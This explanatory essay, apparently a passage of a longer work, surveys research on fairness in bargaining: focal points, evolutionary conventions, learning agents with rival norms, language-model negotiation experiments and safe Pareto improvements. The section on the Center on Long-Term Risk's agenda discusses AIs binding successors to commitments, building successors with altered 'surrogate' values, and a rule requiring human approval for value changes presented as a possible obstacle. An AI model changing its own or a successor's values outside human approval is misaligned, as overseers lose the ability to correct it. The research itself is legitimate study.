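It is also unclear how far people recognise earned entitlements. Hoffman and colleagues reported in 1994 that proposers in the ultimatum game offered less if they had earned their role than if they had received it by chance. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three failed attempts to reproduce this result, with more than 1,250 participants in total. An agent that bases its claim on having earned its position can't assume that the other side will accept the argument, or even that most people in its place would make it.

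In a single negotiation, an opponent often can't tell whether Irene is a convinced libertarian or has picked the ideal that pays her best. One clue is what she says when the roles are reversed. A libertarian who had produced only 200 would claim only 200, while someone who chooses principles by their results would become an egalitarian. An agent can also ask itself what it would claim with the roles reversed. It can reduce its own bias by settling on a criterion before it knows which side it will be on, like the participants who read the testimony first. Irene and Leo would still disagree, but only about the principle.

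Penalties work less well against sincere bias than against deliberate exaggeration. Leo can avoid a penalty by claiming less if he knows he is overclaiming, but if he believes his claim is fair, he may accept the loss and blame Irene for it. Babcock and colleagues likewise expected litigants to learn slowly, because anyone disappointed by a verdict can always conclude that the judge was unfair.

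## Taking the criterion from what others expect

Irene and Leo hold different principles, and neither is obviously mistaken. An agent could call fair whatever most other agents would settle on independently, without deciding which principle is right. It would then rarely waste anything, because most of its opponents would have the same standard. This works only if most agents would settle on the same thing.

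### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied how people coordinate when they can't talk to each other. Suppose two people each name a number from 1 to 100 and win a prize if the numbers match. Random choices would match only 1 time in 100, and the rules give no reason to prefer one number to another. But people often converge on 1, 50 or 100, as Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) note in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that stands out to both players and that each expects to stand out to the other.

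Bargainers face a similar problem. In the simplest bargaining game, two players each demand part of a fixed sum. They get what they demanded if the demands fit within the sum, and nothing otherwise. If Jack is sure that Jill will demand 10%, his best demand is 90%, and if she is sure that he will demand 90%, her best demand is 10%. The same holds for every other division of the whole sum, so each division is a Nash equilibrium. Yet Alexander and Skyrms (1999) report in *Bargaining with Neighbors* that people in experiments on this game always split the sum equally.

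Yudkowsky's "Galactic Schelling Point" applies the idea to standards of fairness but doesn't specify the shared standard. An equal split is the obvious candidate when the agents' positions are identical, but Alice's and Bob's positions differ. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and ROSE rules give them different outcomes, and each has a theorem in its favour.

Some focal points depend on payoffs, like an equal split, and others on labels, as when two villages divide a valley at the river simply because the river is there. The review *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* also counts precedent and the parties' identities as labels. Labels help less when the parties' interests conflict, and parties with no common history may not notice the same ones. A standard for strangers therefore has to come mostly from the payoffs.

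### How many exploitable opponents a standard can survive

A commenter on *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* warned that even a standard N that nearly everyone holds can break down if a few agents would accept a worse point N′.

To see how large a penalty prevents this, suppose Carol and her opponents divide $100. Most opponents insist on (50, 50), but a share s would concede more if she asked. Everyone uses the same penalty p, so under each agent's list, the opponent loses p dollars for every dollar the agent gives up. Carol considers claiming k dollars more than half.

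Against an opponent who insists on half, let a be the amount by which Carol falls short of $50, and b the amount by which the opponent does. The opponent's list requires a = pb. Carol's list starts with the opponent k dollars short, and takes off another p for each dollar that she gives up from 50 + k, so b = k + p(k + a). Solving the two equations gives

a = pk/(1 − p) and b = k/(1 − p)

Carol gains k from each exploitable opponent and loses a = pk/(1 − p) against each of the others. If a share s of opponents are exploitable, she gains on average when sk > (1 − s)pk/(1 − p), or s > p. To prevent this, the penalty p must be at least s, however much extra she claims. The table shows what happens if she claims $60.

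| Penalty | Carol's payoff against an opponent who insists on $50 | That opponent's payoff | Payoff to each if both claim $60 | Exploitable share above which claiming $60 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 | $40 | $40 | 0% |
| 0.05 | $49.5 | $39.5 | $38.9 | 5% |
| 0.1 | $48.9 | $38.9 | $37.8 | 10% |
| 0.25 | $46.7 | $36.7 | $33.3 | 25% |
| 0.5 | $40 | $30 | $20 | 50% |

Suppose the penalty is 0.1 and 15% of opponents are exploitable. Carol averages about $50.6 by claiming $60, so she and everyone else have a small incentive to do it. The incentive doesn't shrink as the practice spreads. Against an opponent who also claims $60, she gets $37.8 by claiming $60 and $38.9 by claiming $50, so claiming the extra $10 still costs her only $1.1. Once all the non-exploitable agents claim $60, each averages about $41, so the exploitable minority has made bargaining worse for everyone by accepting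 bad deals.

The threshold depends on how much the opponent loses when Carol gains. In the prisoner's dilemma used to illustrate fair sets, where Dave loses twice what Carol gains, the same penalty of 0.1 gave a threshold of 17.5%. Carol can also reduce her loss by dropping her own penalty. In the $100 example, she then loses only pk, and the claim is worthwhile if s exceeds p/(1 + p), which is 9.1% instead of 10%.

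So a small penalty is safe only if exploitable agents are rare, though it wastes less in honest disagreements. The calculation doesn't determine where N should be, because a penalty protects any widely shared standard equally well.

### How a convention can settle on the Nash outcome

History might supply the missing point. In 1993, the economist Peyton Young modelled how two populations, such as landlords and tenants, could develop a shared way of dividing a sum without anyone designing it. The model works as follows:

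1. In each period, one member of each population is drawn at random. Both name a demand, and they get what they demanded if the demands are compatible.
2. Each first looks at a random sample of the other population's recent demands, and makes the demand that would do best against that sample.
3. Now and then, someone makes a mistake and demands something else.

Once recent demands all fit one division, the best replies keep it in place, so it becomes a convention. A cluster of mistakes can still disrupt it. Young proved that as mistakes become rarer, the populations spend almost all their time at one convention. If both populations use samples of the same size, that convention is the Nash outcome.

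To see why, suppose one population is in Alice's position and another is in Bob's. The convention is (10, 5), but some Bobs mistakenly demand 5.5. An Alice who keeps demanding 10 gets nothing from those Bobs. If she demands 9, she is sure of a deal but gives up 10% of her payoff. She therefore switches to 9 if more than 10% of the demands in her sample are for 5.5. A Bob who sees Alices demanding 11 can drop from 5 to 4.5, also giving up 10%, so his threshold is the same. At other conventions, the two thresholds differ.

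| Convention | Share of higher demands that makes Alice give way | Share of higher demands that makes Bob give way |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian, (6.7, 6.7) | 15% | 7.5% |
| Nash, (10, 5) | 10% | 10% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, (11.1, 4.4) | 9% | 11.3% |
| ROSE, (12, 4) | 8.3% | 12.5% |
| (16, 2) | 6.3% | 25% |

A convention is only as stable as the lower of its two thresholds, because mistakes that reach that threshold are enough to move the convention. The Nash outcome has the highest lower threshold, since the product of the payoffs peaks where a small concession would reduce either side's payoff by the same percentage. Percentages don't depend on the units of utility, so the agents don't have to compare their utilities.

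This derivation gives an agent a reason to expect others to use the Nash rule, but the reason has little to do with fairness. Suppose Alices sample 20 past demands and Bobs only 10. It then takes twice as many mistakes to make up a given percentage of an Alice's sample as of a Bob's, so Alices are harder to persuade, and the most stable convention shifts to (13.3, 3.3). The side with more information gets more, although nothing else about the problem has changed.

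Young's agents also assume that the future will resemble the past. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) let some agents predict how the other side would respond to the record of past play, and then respond to that prediction. This helps the clever agents in some cases, but the Nash outcome still results if everyone is equally well informed about past play.

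The outcome also depends on the type of mistake people make. In a related model from 1998, where the two sides must name the same contract, Young found that random mistakes lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. If people instead deliberately deviate towards contracts that would benefit their own side, the model leads to the Nash outcome. Other patterns of error produce the other major bargaining rules. As with meta-bargaining, a theorist can obtain different rules by changing details of the process.

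### Dividing a cake in a simulated population

In *Evolution of the Social Contract*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms studies conventions through an even simpler problem, in which two people divide a chocolate cake that neither has a special claim to. He asks whether equal division would evolve among agents who have no concept of fairness and just copy whatever succeeds.

Alexander and Skyrms simulated bargaining over a stack of ten dimes. Each agent has a fixed demand and meets others at random. Demands that earn more than average spread, while those that earn less decline. They ran the simulation 100,000 times from random starting points.

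| Final state of the population | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62,209 |
| Some demand 4, the rest 6 | 27,469 |
| Some demand 3, the rest 7 | 8,801 |
| Some demand 2, the rest 8 | 1,483 |
| Some demand 1, the rest 9 | 38 |

Equal division is the most common result, but the population gets stuck in another state in almost 38% of runs. In the 4–6 state, two-thirds of agents demand 4 dimes and always get them. The other third demand 6 and succeed only against those who demand 4, so they also average 4. A newcomer who demands 5 also succeeds only against those who demand 4, and so averages 3.3. The population therefore stays in this state, although everyone would average 5 if they all demanded 5.

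Occasional mistakes eventually move the population out of the state in which some agents demand 6. Young showed that if mistakes are rare enough, the population spends nearly all its time at equal division in the long run. But Alexander and Skyrms point out that this could take a very long time, because in a population of 10,000, some 1,334 of the agents who demand 6 would have to try demanding 5 at the same time.

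Equal division spreads much more reliably if agents bargain with their neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 agents on a square grid. Each agent bargains with the eight around it, then copies the most successful of them if that neighbour is doing better than it is. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. It failed only when fewer than 17 of the initial agents demanded half.

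Equal division spreads because clusters of agents who demand half grow at their edges. An agent just inside the edge has eight neighbours who also demand 5 dimes, so it earns 40. An agent just outside who demands 6 has at least three neighbours who demand 5, so it earns at most 30. Agents at the edge therefore copy the ones just inside it, and the cluster grows. To check that location caused the difference, Alexander and Skyrms gave each agent new random neighbours in every generation. Equal division then took over in only 68–70% of runs.

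These simulations make it plausible that an agent dividing a cake will meet opponents who expect half. They are much less informative about Alice and Bob, because the simulated agents have identical positions, so there is only one equal division.

### What people treat as the natural split

Even in a simple game, people may disagree about what should be equal. Alvin Roth and several colleagues studied this by having pairs of people bargain over how to divide 100 lottery tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, and the two players' prizes can differ. If the players don't agree on a division, neither wins anything.

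The design makes standard theory easy to test. A player either wins their own prize or doesn't, so their chance of winning can measure their utility. The attainable payoffs then don't depend on what the prizes are worth. A rule that is Pareto optimal, symmetric and scale-invariant gives each player 50 tickets, and learning the size of the other player's prize should not change the split.

Knowing each other's prizes affects the division bargainers agree on. Suppose two players are dividing lottery tickets that determine each one's chance of winning their own prize, which is $20 for one and $5 for the other. A 50–50 division gives them equal chances, while giving 20% of the tickets to the player with the $20 prize and 80% to the other gives each an expected $4. Players who know only their own prizes can't work out the second division. When Roth and his colleagues revealed both prizes, agreements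 shifted towards equal expected winnings. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reviews several of these experiments.

Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, varied which player knew both prizes and whether this was common knowledge, meaning that each player knew what the other knew, knew that the other knew this, and so on. Both affected the outcomes. A simple dislike of inequality could explain why a player's own knowledge matters, but not why the opponent's awareness of that knowledge matters. A demand for 80 tickets is more credible if the opponent can see the reason for it, so the effect of common knowledge supports an explanation based on focal points.

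Roth later suggested that bargainers look for an opening position they have special reason to expect the other side to take seriously. Some pairs settle at one focal point, some at the other, and some in between. When Crawford (2013) reviewed the experiments in *Behavioural Economics*, it was still unresolved whether standard theory could account for this.

Equal monetary payoffs are an especially strong focal point, but *Focality and equality efficiency tradeoffs in bargaining* notes that in nearly all relevant experiments the equal outcome also produced the largest total. These experiments therefore provide little evidence of what people expect when equal payoffs would reduce the total.

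If an agent takes its standard from focal points, its opponents can also influence it by changing what is common knowledge, without threatening anyone or lying about what is fair. In the lottery example, the player with the $5 prize gains if both prizes become common knowledge, and the player with the $20 prize gains by keeping them secret.

### Learning agents with different norms

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) trained pairs of computer programs to cooperate and then matched programs from different pairs. This directly tests what happens when no common standard exists.

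One of their games has two actions, B and S. If both players choose B, their payoffs are (4, 1), and if both choose S, their payoffs are (2, 2). Otherwise they get nothing. B gives the larger total, S gives the worse-off player more, and tossing a shared coin to choose between them gives (3, 1.5) on average, which has the largest product of payoffs. The players can therefore defend three different ways of cooperating. By contrast, if a game is symmetric and the players can toss a shared coin, every impartial standard recommends the same even-handed solution.

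Some of the agents used LOLA, a learning method that takes account of how an agent's behaviour affects what its opponent learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, separately trained LOLA agents cooperated when they met. In the game with B and S, each pair that trained together settled on a stable convention, as Young's populations did. These conventions were efficient but differed between training runs, so agents from different runs often failed to coordinate.

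Stastny and colleagues gave agents an explicit welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes for the pair. The agents learned to cooperate in the way their formula ranked highest and to punish opponents who did otherwise. The hardest test was a game where two players collect coins on a grid. Under a utilitarian formula, the players should always collect a shared coin together, which benefits one of them more. If the formula penalises inequality instead, the disadvantaged player can sometimes take a coin alone.

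The table gives the scores for each combination. A score of 1 means the players did as well as possible by one of the two formulas, and 0 means cooperation broke down completely. An adaptive agent can follow either formula.

| Formula of one player | Other player: utilitarian | Other player: inequality-averse | Other player: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
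| Adaptive | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the players used different formulas, the score was only 0.12 in one arrangement but 0.92 in the reverse one. This is probably because the formulas conflict only when the disadvantaged player takes a coin that its partner thinks it shouldn't. If the advantaged player is utilitarian, it sees this as cheating and punishes it. If the roles are reversed, the advantaged player would allow its partner to take the coin, but the partner never does, so nobody is punished.

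The adaptive agents begin with one formula. When an opponent's behaviour departs from it, they check whether the behaviour fits the other formula. If it does, they choose again at random which formula to follow. They punish only behaviour that fits neither. In the arrangement that scored 0.12, the score rises to 0.69 if the inequality-averse player is adaptive and to 0.91 if the utilitarian player is.

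The drawback of this flexibility is that an adaptive agent whose opponent will only follow one formula ends up following that formula too, even if it would have preferred the other. Stastny and colleagues also proved a limit on how well inflexible agents can do. Suppose two norms are each an equilibrium, so neither player could gain by departing from either one. If the players follow different norms, neither can get more than the lower of the payoffs that the two norms would give it. Otherwise it would have had a reason to depart from one of them.

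In the game with B and S, a player who insists on (4, 1) and an opponent who insists on (2, 2) can therefore get at most (2, 1). Armstrong's variant would give them the same payoffs. A policy that does better against an opponent with a rival norm can't be an equilibrium, and opponents can exploit it.

The agents in these experiments were small neural networks that knew each other's rewards exactly and could choose between only two formulas. Stastny and colleagues hoped that later agents might discuss the principles themselves. Language models can do that, but experiments on them have mostly been about other questions.

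### Bargaining between language models

The closest recent test is *Sharing the Road* (2026), in which language models bargain over road space on behalf of automated and human-driven vehicles. In 135 trials, aggressive and fairness-oriented agents differed in how often they agreed and how they divided the road. Fairness-oriented objectives seemed to make agreement easier. When only one side had a fairness-oriented objective, the result depended on which side it was. Two aggressive agents could use the road very efficiently when they agreed, but some of their negotiations ended in deadlock.

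In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), pairs of models negotiate how a hospital should allocate scarce resources among patients. One model receives ethical guidelines, and the other either has no special instructions or is deliberately biased. This setup tests whether a model can resist a bad standard, while Stastny and colleagues studied disagreement between two defensible standards.

Language models share some focal points. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), models negotiated over resources that they needed for different projects, and both asked for the same amount in 12.5% of rounds. In almost half of those rounds, they missed a better outcome. Agents can divide resources equally without finding out what each of them needs, so a focal point can help them agree on a poor deal.

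These models generally reach agreement more easily than they reach a good agreement. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested them as buyers and sellers in 160 tasks. Claude reached the Pareto frontier in 21.2% of its deals and GPT-5.4 in 14.5%, but only about 8% of each model's deals were both efficient and fair. The fairness test was lenient, since on the frontier it accepted any division that gave each side at least about 28% of the gain.

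Aharon and colleagues tested more directly whether models can find a common answer without communicating. They gave more than 20 models questions that groups of people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had tried to answer the same way. The models often did as well as people or better, but failed when the popular answer depended on culture. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote long justifications and then picked the first item from a shuffled list. Telling the models to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans worked much better. Models from the same family also coordinated better than models from different ones.

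They also used a game with conflicting interests, in which two players on opposite sides of a board decide who gets each of several disks. If they disagree about a disk, both lose 20% of its value. When paired with recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B did about as well as a program that gave each disk to the nearer player. So models can find a workable convention when the layout of the board makes one obvious.

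The main results come from open models that are no longer among the strongest, so newer models may coordinate better. Still, agreement in these experiments depended more on shared background than on the amount of reasoning. This is a problem for a "galactic" standard, which agents with no shared background are supposed to find by reasoning.

### Adapting to a population without adapting to an opponent

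If Carol takes her criterion from what others expect, her opponents have a reason to influence what she thinks they expect. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post therefore objected that agents who change their definition of fairness in response to others are "trivially exploitable". But the commenter also asked whether an agent could resist exploitation in each encounter and still adapt its definition to the population as a whole.

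Carol can base her standard of fairness on what others expect without rewarding inflated claims, if her current opponent has almost no influence on the standard she applies to it. Suppose she estimates the fair division of $100 by averaging what her last 100 opponents considered fair, and applies a penalty of 0.1 to anyone who claims more. An opponent who claims $60 instead of $50 loses $1.10 immediately. The claim shifts her standard by only 10 cents, and only for later bargains. The opponent therefore loses money overall unless it expects to bargain with her many more times.

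A large group can still influence Carol's standard. Suppose a share m of the opponents in her sample always claim k dollars more than half, and everyone else claims half. Her standard moves by mk in the group's favour, and the penalty now applies only to the remaining (1 − m)k. Each member gains if mk > p(1 − m)k/(1 − p), which simplifies to m > p. With a penalty of 0.1, a group profits from skewed claims if it makes up more than 10% of the sample. Carol can prevent this by using the median claim instead of the average, since a group must then make up half of the sample to move her standard.

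The median doesn't protect against a standard that most people already follow. If everyone in Bob's position has learned to accept (16, 2), a newcomer who studies past deals will conclude that Bob should get 2. In Young's model, such a convention eventually gives way. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017) let people deliberately reject a convention to get a better deal for their own side, and allow the two sides to differ in size. They show that a convention that is both unequal and inefficient can then last for a very long time if the disadvantaged class is large enough compared with the elite.

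A small group can change a convention that harms it much more easily than a large group can, because a convention changes only when a large enough share of one side rejects it at once. If that share is 20%, an elite of ten needs two members to act together, while a class of 1,000 needs 200.

Carol can avoid copying an unfair convention by looking at what people would choose before they knew their own positions, rather than what they accept now. This is closer to Yudkowsky's idea, which concerns what agents would arrive at independently. However, hypothetical choices are harder to observe than past deals, and the Norwegian students' differing ideals suggest that people would differ in these choices too.

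## Reducing the cost of disagreement without agreeing on fairness

Agents who can't settle on a shared standard of fairness may still agree that a failed negotiation should do less damage. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies were. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their model, each player sends a representative to play a game, and the players can jointly change the representatives' instructions beforehand. The players can rule out some strategies and tell the representatives to value outcomes differently than the players themselves do.

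### Keeping the demands and replacing the clash

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory tell their delegates to accept a lottery with the same odds as the war. For instance, suppose the territory is worth 10 to each of two countries, and each delegate demands either 7 or 3. The countries split the territory equally if both delegates demand 3, and go to war if both demand 7. Each country has an even chance of winning the war but loses 15 in the fighting, so war is worth 5 − 15 = −10 to each.

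| | Country 2 demands 7 | Country 2 demands 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands 7 | (−10, −10) | (7, 3) |
| Country 1 demands 3 | (3, 7) | (5, 5) |

The countries could agree to toss a coin for the territory whenever both delegates demand 7, which would give each country 5 on average. But delegates who took this into account would always demand 7, because 5 is better than the 3 they would get by giving way. Every negotiation would then end in a coin toss, and a country that would otherwise have got 7 would average only 5.

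To make the change safe, the countries also instruct their delegates to treat the coin toss as if it were as bad as war. The delegates then face the same numbers as before and should make the same demands. The outcome changes only if the demands clash, in which case each country gains 15. Neither country has to predict the demands or say which division is fair.

### New payoffs for the same game

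The delegates in this example have to act on payoffs other than the real ones. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) avoid this by changing the real payoffs in proportion. Their example is a game of chicken in which each player can dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives (8, 0). Conceding is always worse for player 2 than swerving, so nobody expects player 2 to concede.

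The two players each write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper instead of playing directly. Binding commitments then turn what they wrote into real actions and payments.

| What players 1 and 2 write | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) |
| Dare, swerve | (5, 1) | (5, 3) |
| Swerve, dare | (1, 5) | (3, 5) |
| Swerve, swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) |

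For example, if only player 1 writes "dare", player 2 concedes and player 1 pays 3 of the resulting 8 units to player 2. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they crash or both swerve. Every new payoff is half of the old one plus 2.5, which is a positive affine transformation, so each player has the same reasons for choosing either option as before. If each player expects the other to swerve, each expects to get 5 and would reject a coin toss over who swerves, because the toss is worth only 3. But neither loses anything by accepting the new game, since it also pays 5 to a player who dares while the other swerves.

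The argument assumes that players ignore options that are always worse for them, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only by such a transformation. Sauerberg and Oesterheld make the same assumptions in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, which studies promises that others can check only after the game.

This method doesn't help Alice and Bob unless they can make payments. Suppose Alice might demand 10 or 11.1, and Bob might demand 5 or 4.4. The outcomes (10, 5) and (11.1, 4.4) are both on the Pareto frontier, so a change that harms neither player must leave both outcomes as they are. But if a transformation au + b leaves two different payoffs unchanged, it leaves every payoff unchanged, including those from a clash. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that this obstacle remains even if the players can commit to destroying some of their own payoff, although such commitments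 help in some other games.

Payments between the players make safe improvements possible in more games. Selling an outsider a contract whose value depends on what the players write makes them possible in essentially every game where the total payoff isn't constant. In experiments on randomly generated games, these additions, especially payments, made safe improvements substantially more common and larger than earlier methods had. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) proposes the same kind of reasoning for comparing mechanisms. It looks for cases where one game is sure to turn out better than another, even though nobody knows which equilibrium the players would reach in either.

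### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni and colleagues study agents who act through computer programs that can read each other's code. Reading the code doesn't by itself prevent clashes. In their example, two people have AI assistants arrange a meeting in one of three slots, worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) to the first and second person. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both people get 0. If one person expects the other's program to give way when it reads that its opponent always insists on one slot, their best choice is a program that always insists on their favourite. If both people reason like this, their programs insist on different slots and they never meet.

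A renegotiation program adds a further stage to whatever program the agent would otherwise have used, which is called the default. It works as follows:

1. Check whether the other program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default.
2. Work out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
3. Propose an outcome that is at least as good for both agents.
4. If both programs propose the same outcome, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the default.

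The assistants could both propose the third slot whenever they would otherwise choose different ones. Each assistant still insists on its owner's favourite slot first, so the owner is no less likely to get it.

Renegotiation changes the result only if both programs agree on an improvement. An agent therefore can't end up worse off by being willing to renegotiate, as long as others don't punish it for that willingness. DiGiovanni and colleagues find such punishment implausible, because a renegotiation program behaves exactly like its default towards anyone it doesn't reach an agreement with. They also assume that an agent who expects the same payoff either way will choose to renegotiate.

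### The guaranteed minimum

Two programs may still disagree about which improvement to make. For instance, one assistant might propose the first slot after every clash and the other the second. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program propose a set of outcomes, which it can adjust after reading the other program. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an efficient outcome from the overlap, much as a cooperative oracle does with fair sets. Unlike fair sets, these sets may not overlap, in which case the programs follow their defaults.

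DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each agent has reason to use a program that secures at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example, this minimum is 1 for each person. To secure its minimum, an agent adds outcomes to its set that give it at least that much and give the other agent exactly the larger of two payoffs: the other agent's own minimum and what the other agent would have got anyway.

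Suppose Alice demands 11.1, Bob demands 5, and a clash gives them (0, 0). On the frontier from (4, 8) to (20, 0), Alice never gets less than 4 and Bob never gets less than 0. Alice adds the outcomes from (4, 0) to (20, 0), where Bob gets nothing. Bob adds those from (4, 0) to (4, 8), where Alice gets 4. The only outcome they both add is (4, 0), so the guarantee gives Alice 4 and Bob nothing.

Their demands don't affect this result, which would be the same if Alice demanded 20 and Bob demanded 8. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with worst-case risks from advanced AI, says the guarantee leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. If Alice conceded to Bob's demand, she would get 10, and if Bob conceded to hers, he would get 4.4. The description therefore fits only agents who demand as much as they can.

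Alice and Bob could reach (10, 4.4) if each proposed every outcome that gives the other no more than they consider fair, as in Armstrong's variant of Yudkowsky's method. But proposing all of these outcomes could leave them with less. Suppose Bob would accept (11.1, 4.4) to avoid getting nothing. If Alice also proposed (10, 5), he could refuse (11.1, 4.4) and leave her with 10. The outcomes she adds for the guarantee don't let him do this, because he gets 0 in all of them. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that no higher minimum is possible in general, since agents with some beliefs would offer nothing better.

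The value of the guarantee depends on how bad a clash is. If Alice and Bob would each lose 50 in a clash, the guarantee raises Alice's payoff from −50 to 4 and Bob's from −50 to 0. But if two people are dividing $100 and get nothing when they disagree, the guarantee adds nothing, because the efficient outcomes include giving everything to either person, which makes each person's minimum 0.

The argument also has a gap. If Bob knows that Alice will offer him 0 instead of −50 after any clash, he has much less to lose by making a harsher proposal. The Center credits Lukas Finnveden with this objection. It answers that Alice should offer the minimum only if Bob doesn't bargain harder because of the offer, so that he would lose the offer by trying to exploit it. The Center says this fix appears straightforward, but it still has to confirm that the fix works formally.

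### The April 2026 agenda

In his research agenda for the Center, DiGiovanni argues that safe Pareto improvements could prevent catastrophic conflict between AI systems that can make credible commitments. He gives two reasons for preferring them to other ways of reducing conflict. First, the agents don't have to agree on how to split what they are bargaining over, which even advanced AIs might fail to do. Second, the main examples of these improvements don't change what each side demands, since raising demands would make conflict more likely and lowering them would make an agent easier to exploit.

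One of these examples is a surrogate goal, where an agent designs its successor to care about something new so that others will threaten that instead of what the agent originally valued. For instance, the successor might dislike a harmless pattern of lights as much as it dislikes the bombing of a city. A threatener could demand just as much by threatening to display the lights, but carrying out the threat if the successor refused would do no real damage.

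The Center on Long-Term Risk expects AIs to use safe Pareto improvements by default, but sees several ways this could fail:

- An agent may stay out because it expects others to bargain harder against agents who take part.
- Agents may insist on different improvements, as the two assistants did with their slots.
- An agent may commit itself too early. Two AIs could each bind a successor to demand 60% of a resource before either has verified what the other did.
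- Developers may rule out an improvement by accident. Suppose they forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs wiped out humanity, nobody could approve a surrogate goal.

The Center plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments, fail to suggest a safe improvement when one is clearly advisable, or misunderstand what counts as one. It also plans to check whether models are overconfident about questions that experts still dispute. The tests would start with conversations and move on to negotiations between models that delegate to other models. The Center warns that training based on the results could backfire, for example by making models delay commitments that would have helped.

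The Center on Long-Term Risk reports in its *Summer Update 2026* that it has posted a brief account of its first tests of whether models make commitments that rule out safe improvements. It is also building a benchmark of how well models reason about safe improvements, but says that its very limited capacity is holding the work back. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes how he intends to extend the tests and what he would count as an unambiguous failure. A later post on the Center's *Research* page discusses three reasons an agent might not take part in a safe improvement: the incentive to demand more, the wish to signal aggressiveness, and disagreement about which improvement to use. The most concrete new results, from Sauerberg and Oesterheld, concern mathematical games.

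### Cheaper clashes and larger demands

Even if delegates follow their instructions, the countries that send them know that a clash now does less damage, so they may choose tougher delegates, much as people with insurance may take more risks.

The table shows how the real cost of a clash affects the two countries if they stop bargaining as though a clash still meant war. The last column applies Samin's formula for giving in to threats, assuming a country considers an equal split fair.

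| Payoff to each country from a clash | Chance of the other giving way above which demanding 7 pays | Limit on how often a country can give way and still deter a demand for 7 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (war) | 87% | 88% |
| 3 (the guaranteed minimum) | 0% | 50% |
| 5 (coin toss) | demanding 7 always pays | 0% |

If a clash is worth 3 to each country, a country facing a demand for 7 gets 3 whether it gives way or refuses. It can always refuse without losing anything, which makes the demand much less effective. But its opponent also loses nothing by holding out. If both demand 7, each gets 3 instead of the 5 they would get from an equal split.

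The Center on Long-Term Risk replies that other agents will refuse to take part if their participation leads an agent to demand more. It considers two ways to define the condition that participation must not raise an agent's demands. Under participation independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side hadn't taken part, so the other side can't weaken its own position by joining. Under foreknowledge independence, an agent makes the same demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side wouldn't take part.

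The example of the two countries shows why the difference matters. Suppose country 1 has to fix its demand before it learns whether country 2 has agreed to replace war with a coin toss, and thinks there is a 90% chance that it has. A clash is then worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 to country 1 on average. This is more than the 3 it would get by giving way, so it demands 7. Its demand doesn't depend on what country 2 decides, so it satisfies participation independence. But if it had known that country 2 would refuse the coin toss, it would have demanded 7 only if it thought country 2 at least 87% likely to give way. Country 1's hope that a coin toss would settle any clash has therefore made war more likely.

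DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs satisfy participation independence, because the agents submit them simultaneously and each program makes the same demand whether or not the other renegotiates. The Center admits it has no precise argument for also requiring foreknowledge independence, though some researchers consider it important. If it is necessary, an agent should probably adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitment. The successor that sets the demands would then care about the surrogate threats it provokes, and so have a reason not to demand too much.

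### Choosing the original demands

A safe Pareto improvement preserves the advantages that agents had in the original game. In the game of chicken, a player who would have got 1 gets 3 under the commitments, but the opponent still gets 5. If Bob has learned to accept (16, 2), no clash occurs, so there is nothing to improve. DiGiovanni and colleagues say they only partially solve the problem of choosing between improvements.

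Replacing a clash can also require a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The coin toss reflects the assumption that each country had an even chance of winning the war. If country 1 believes its chance was 70%, it may accept only a lottery with those odds, while country 2 insists on a coin toss. Proposing sets of outcomes lets them agree on the guaranteed minimum, but doesn't establish which lottery is right.

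Oesterheld has pointed out that showing an improvement is better than the original strategies doesn't show that it is better than every alternative. Alice may do better by demanding 11.1 when a clash would do little damage than when it would do a lot, but she might do better still by demanding 10. The Center suggests looking for changes that improve on any strategy an agent might start with, as renegotiation is meant to do. Alice can add renegotiation to a demand for 10, 11.1 or 20, so renegotiation gives her no reason to prefer one demand over another.
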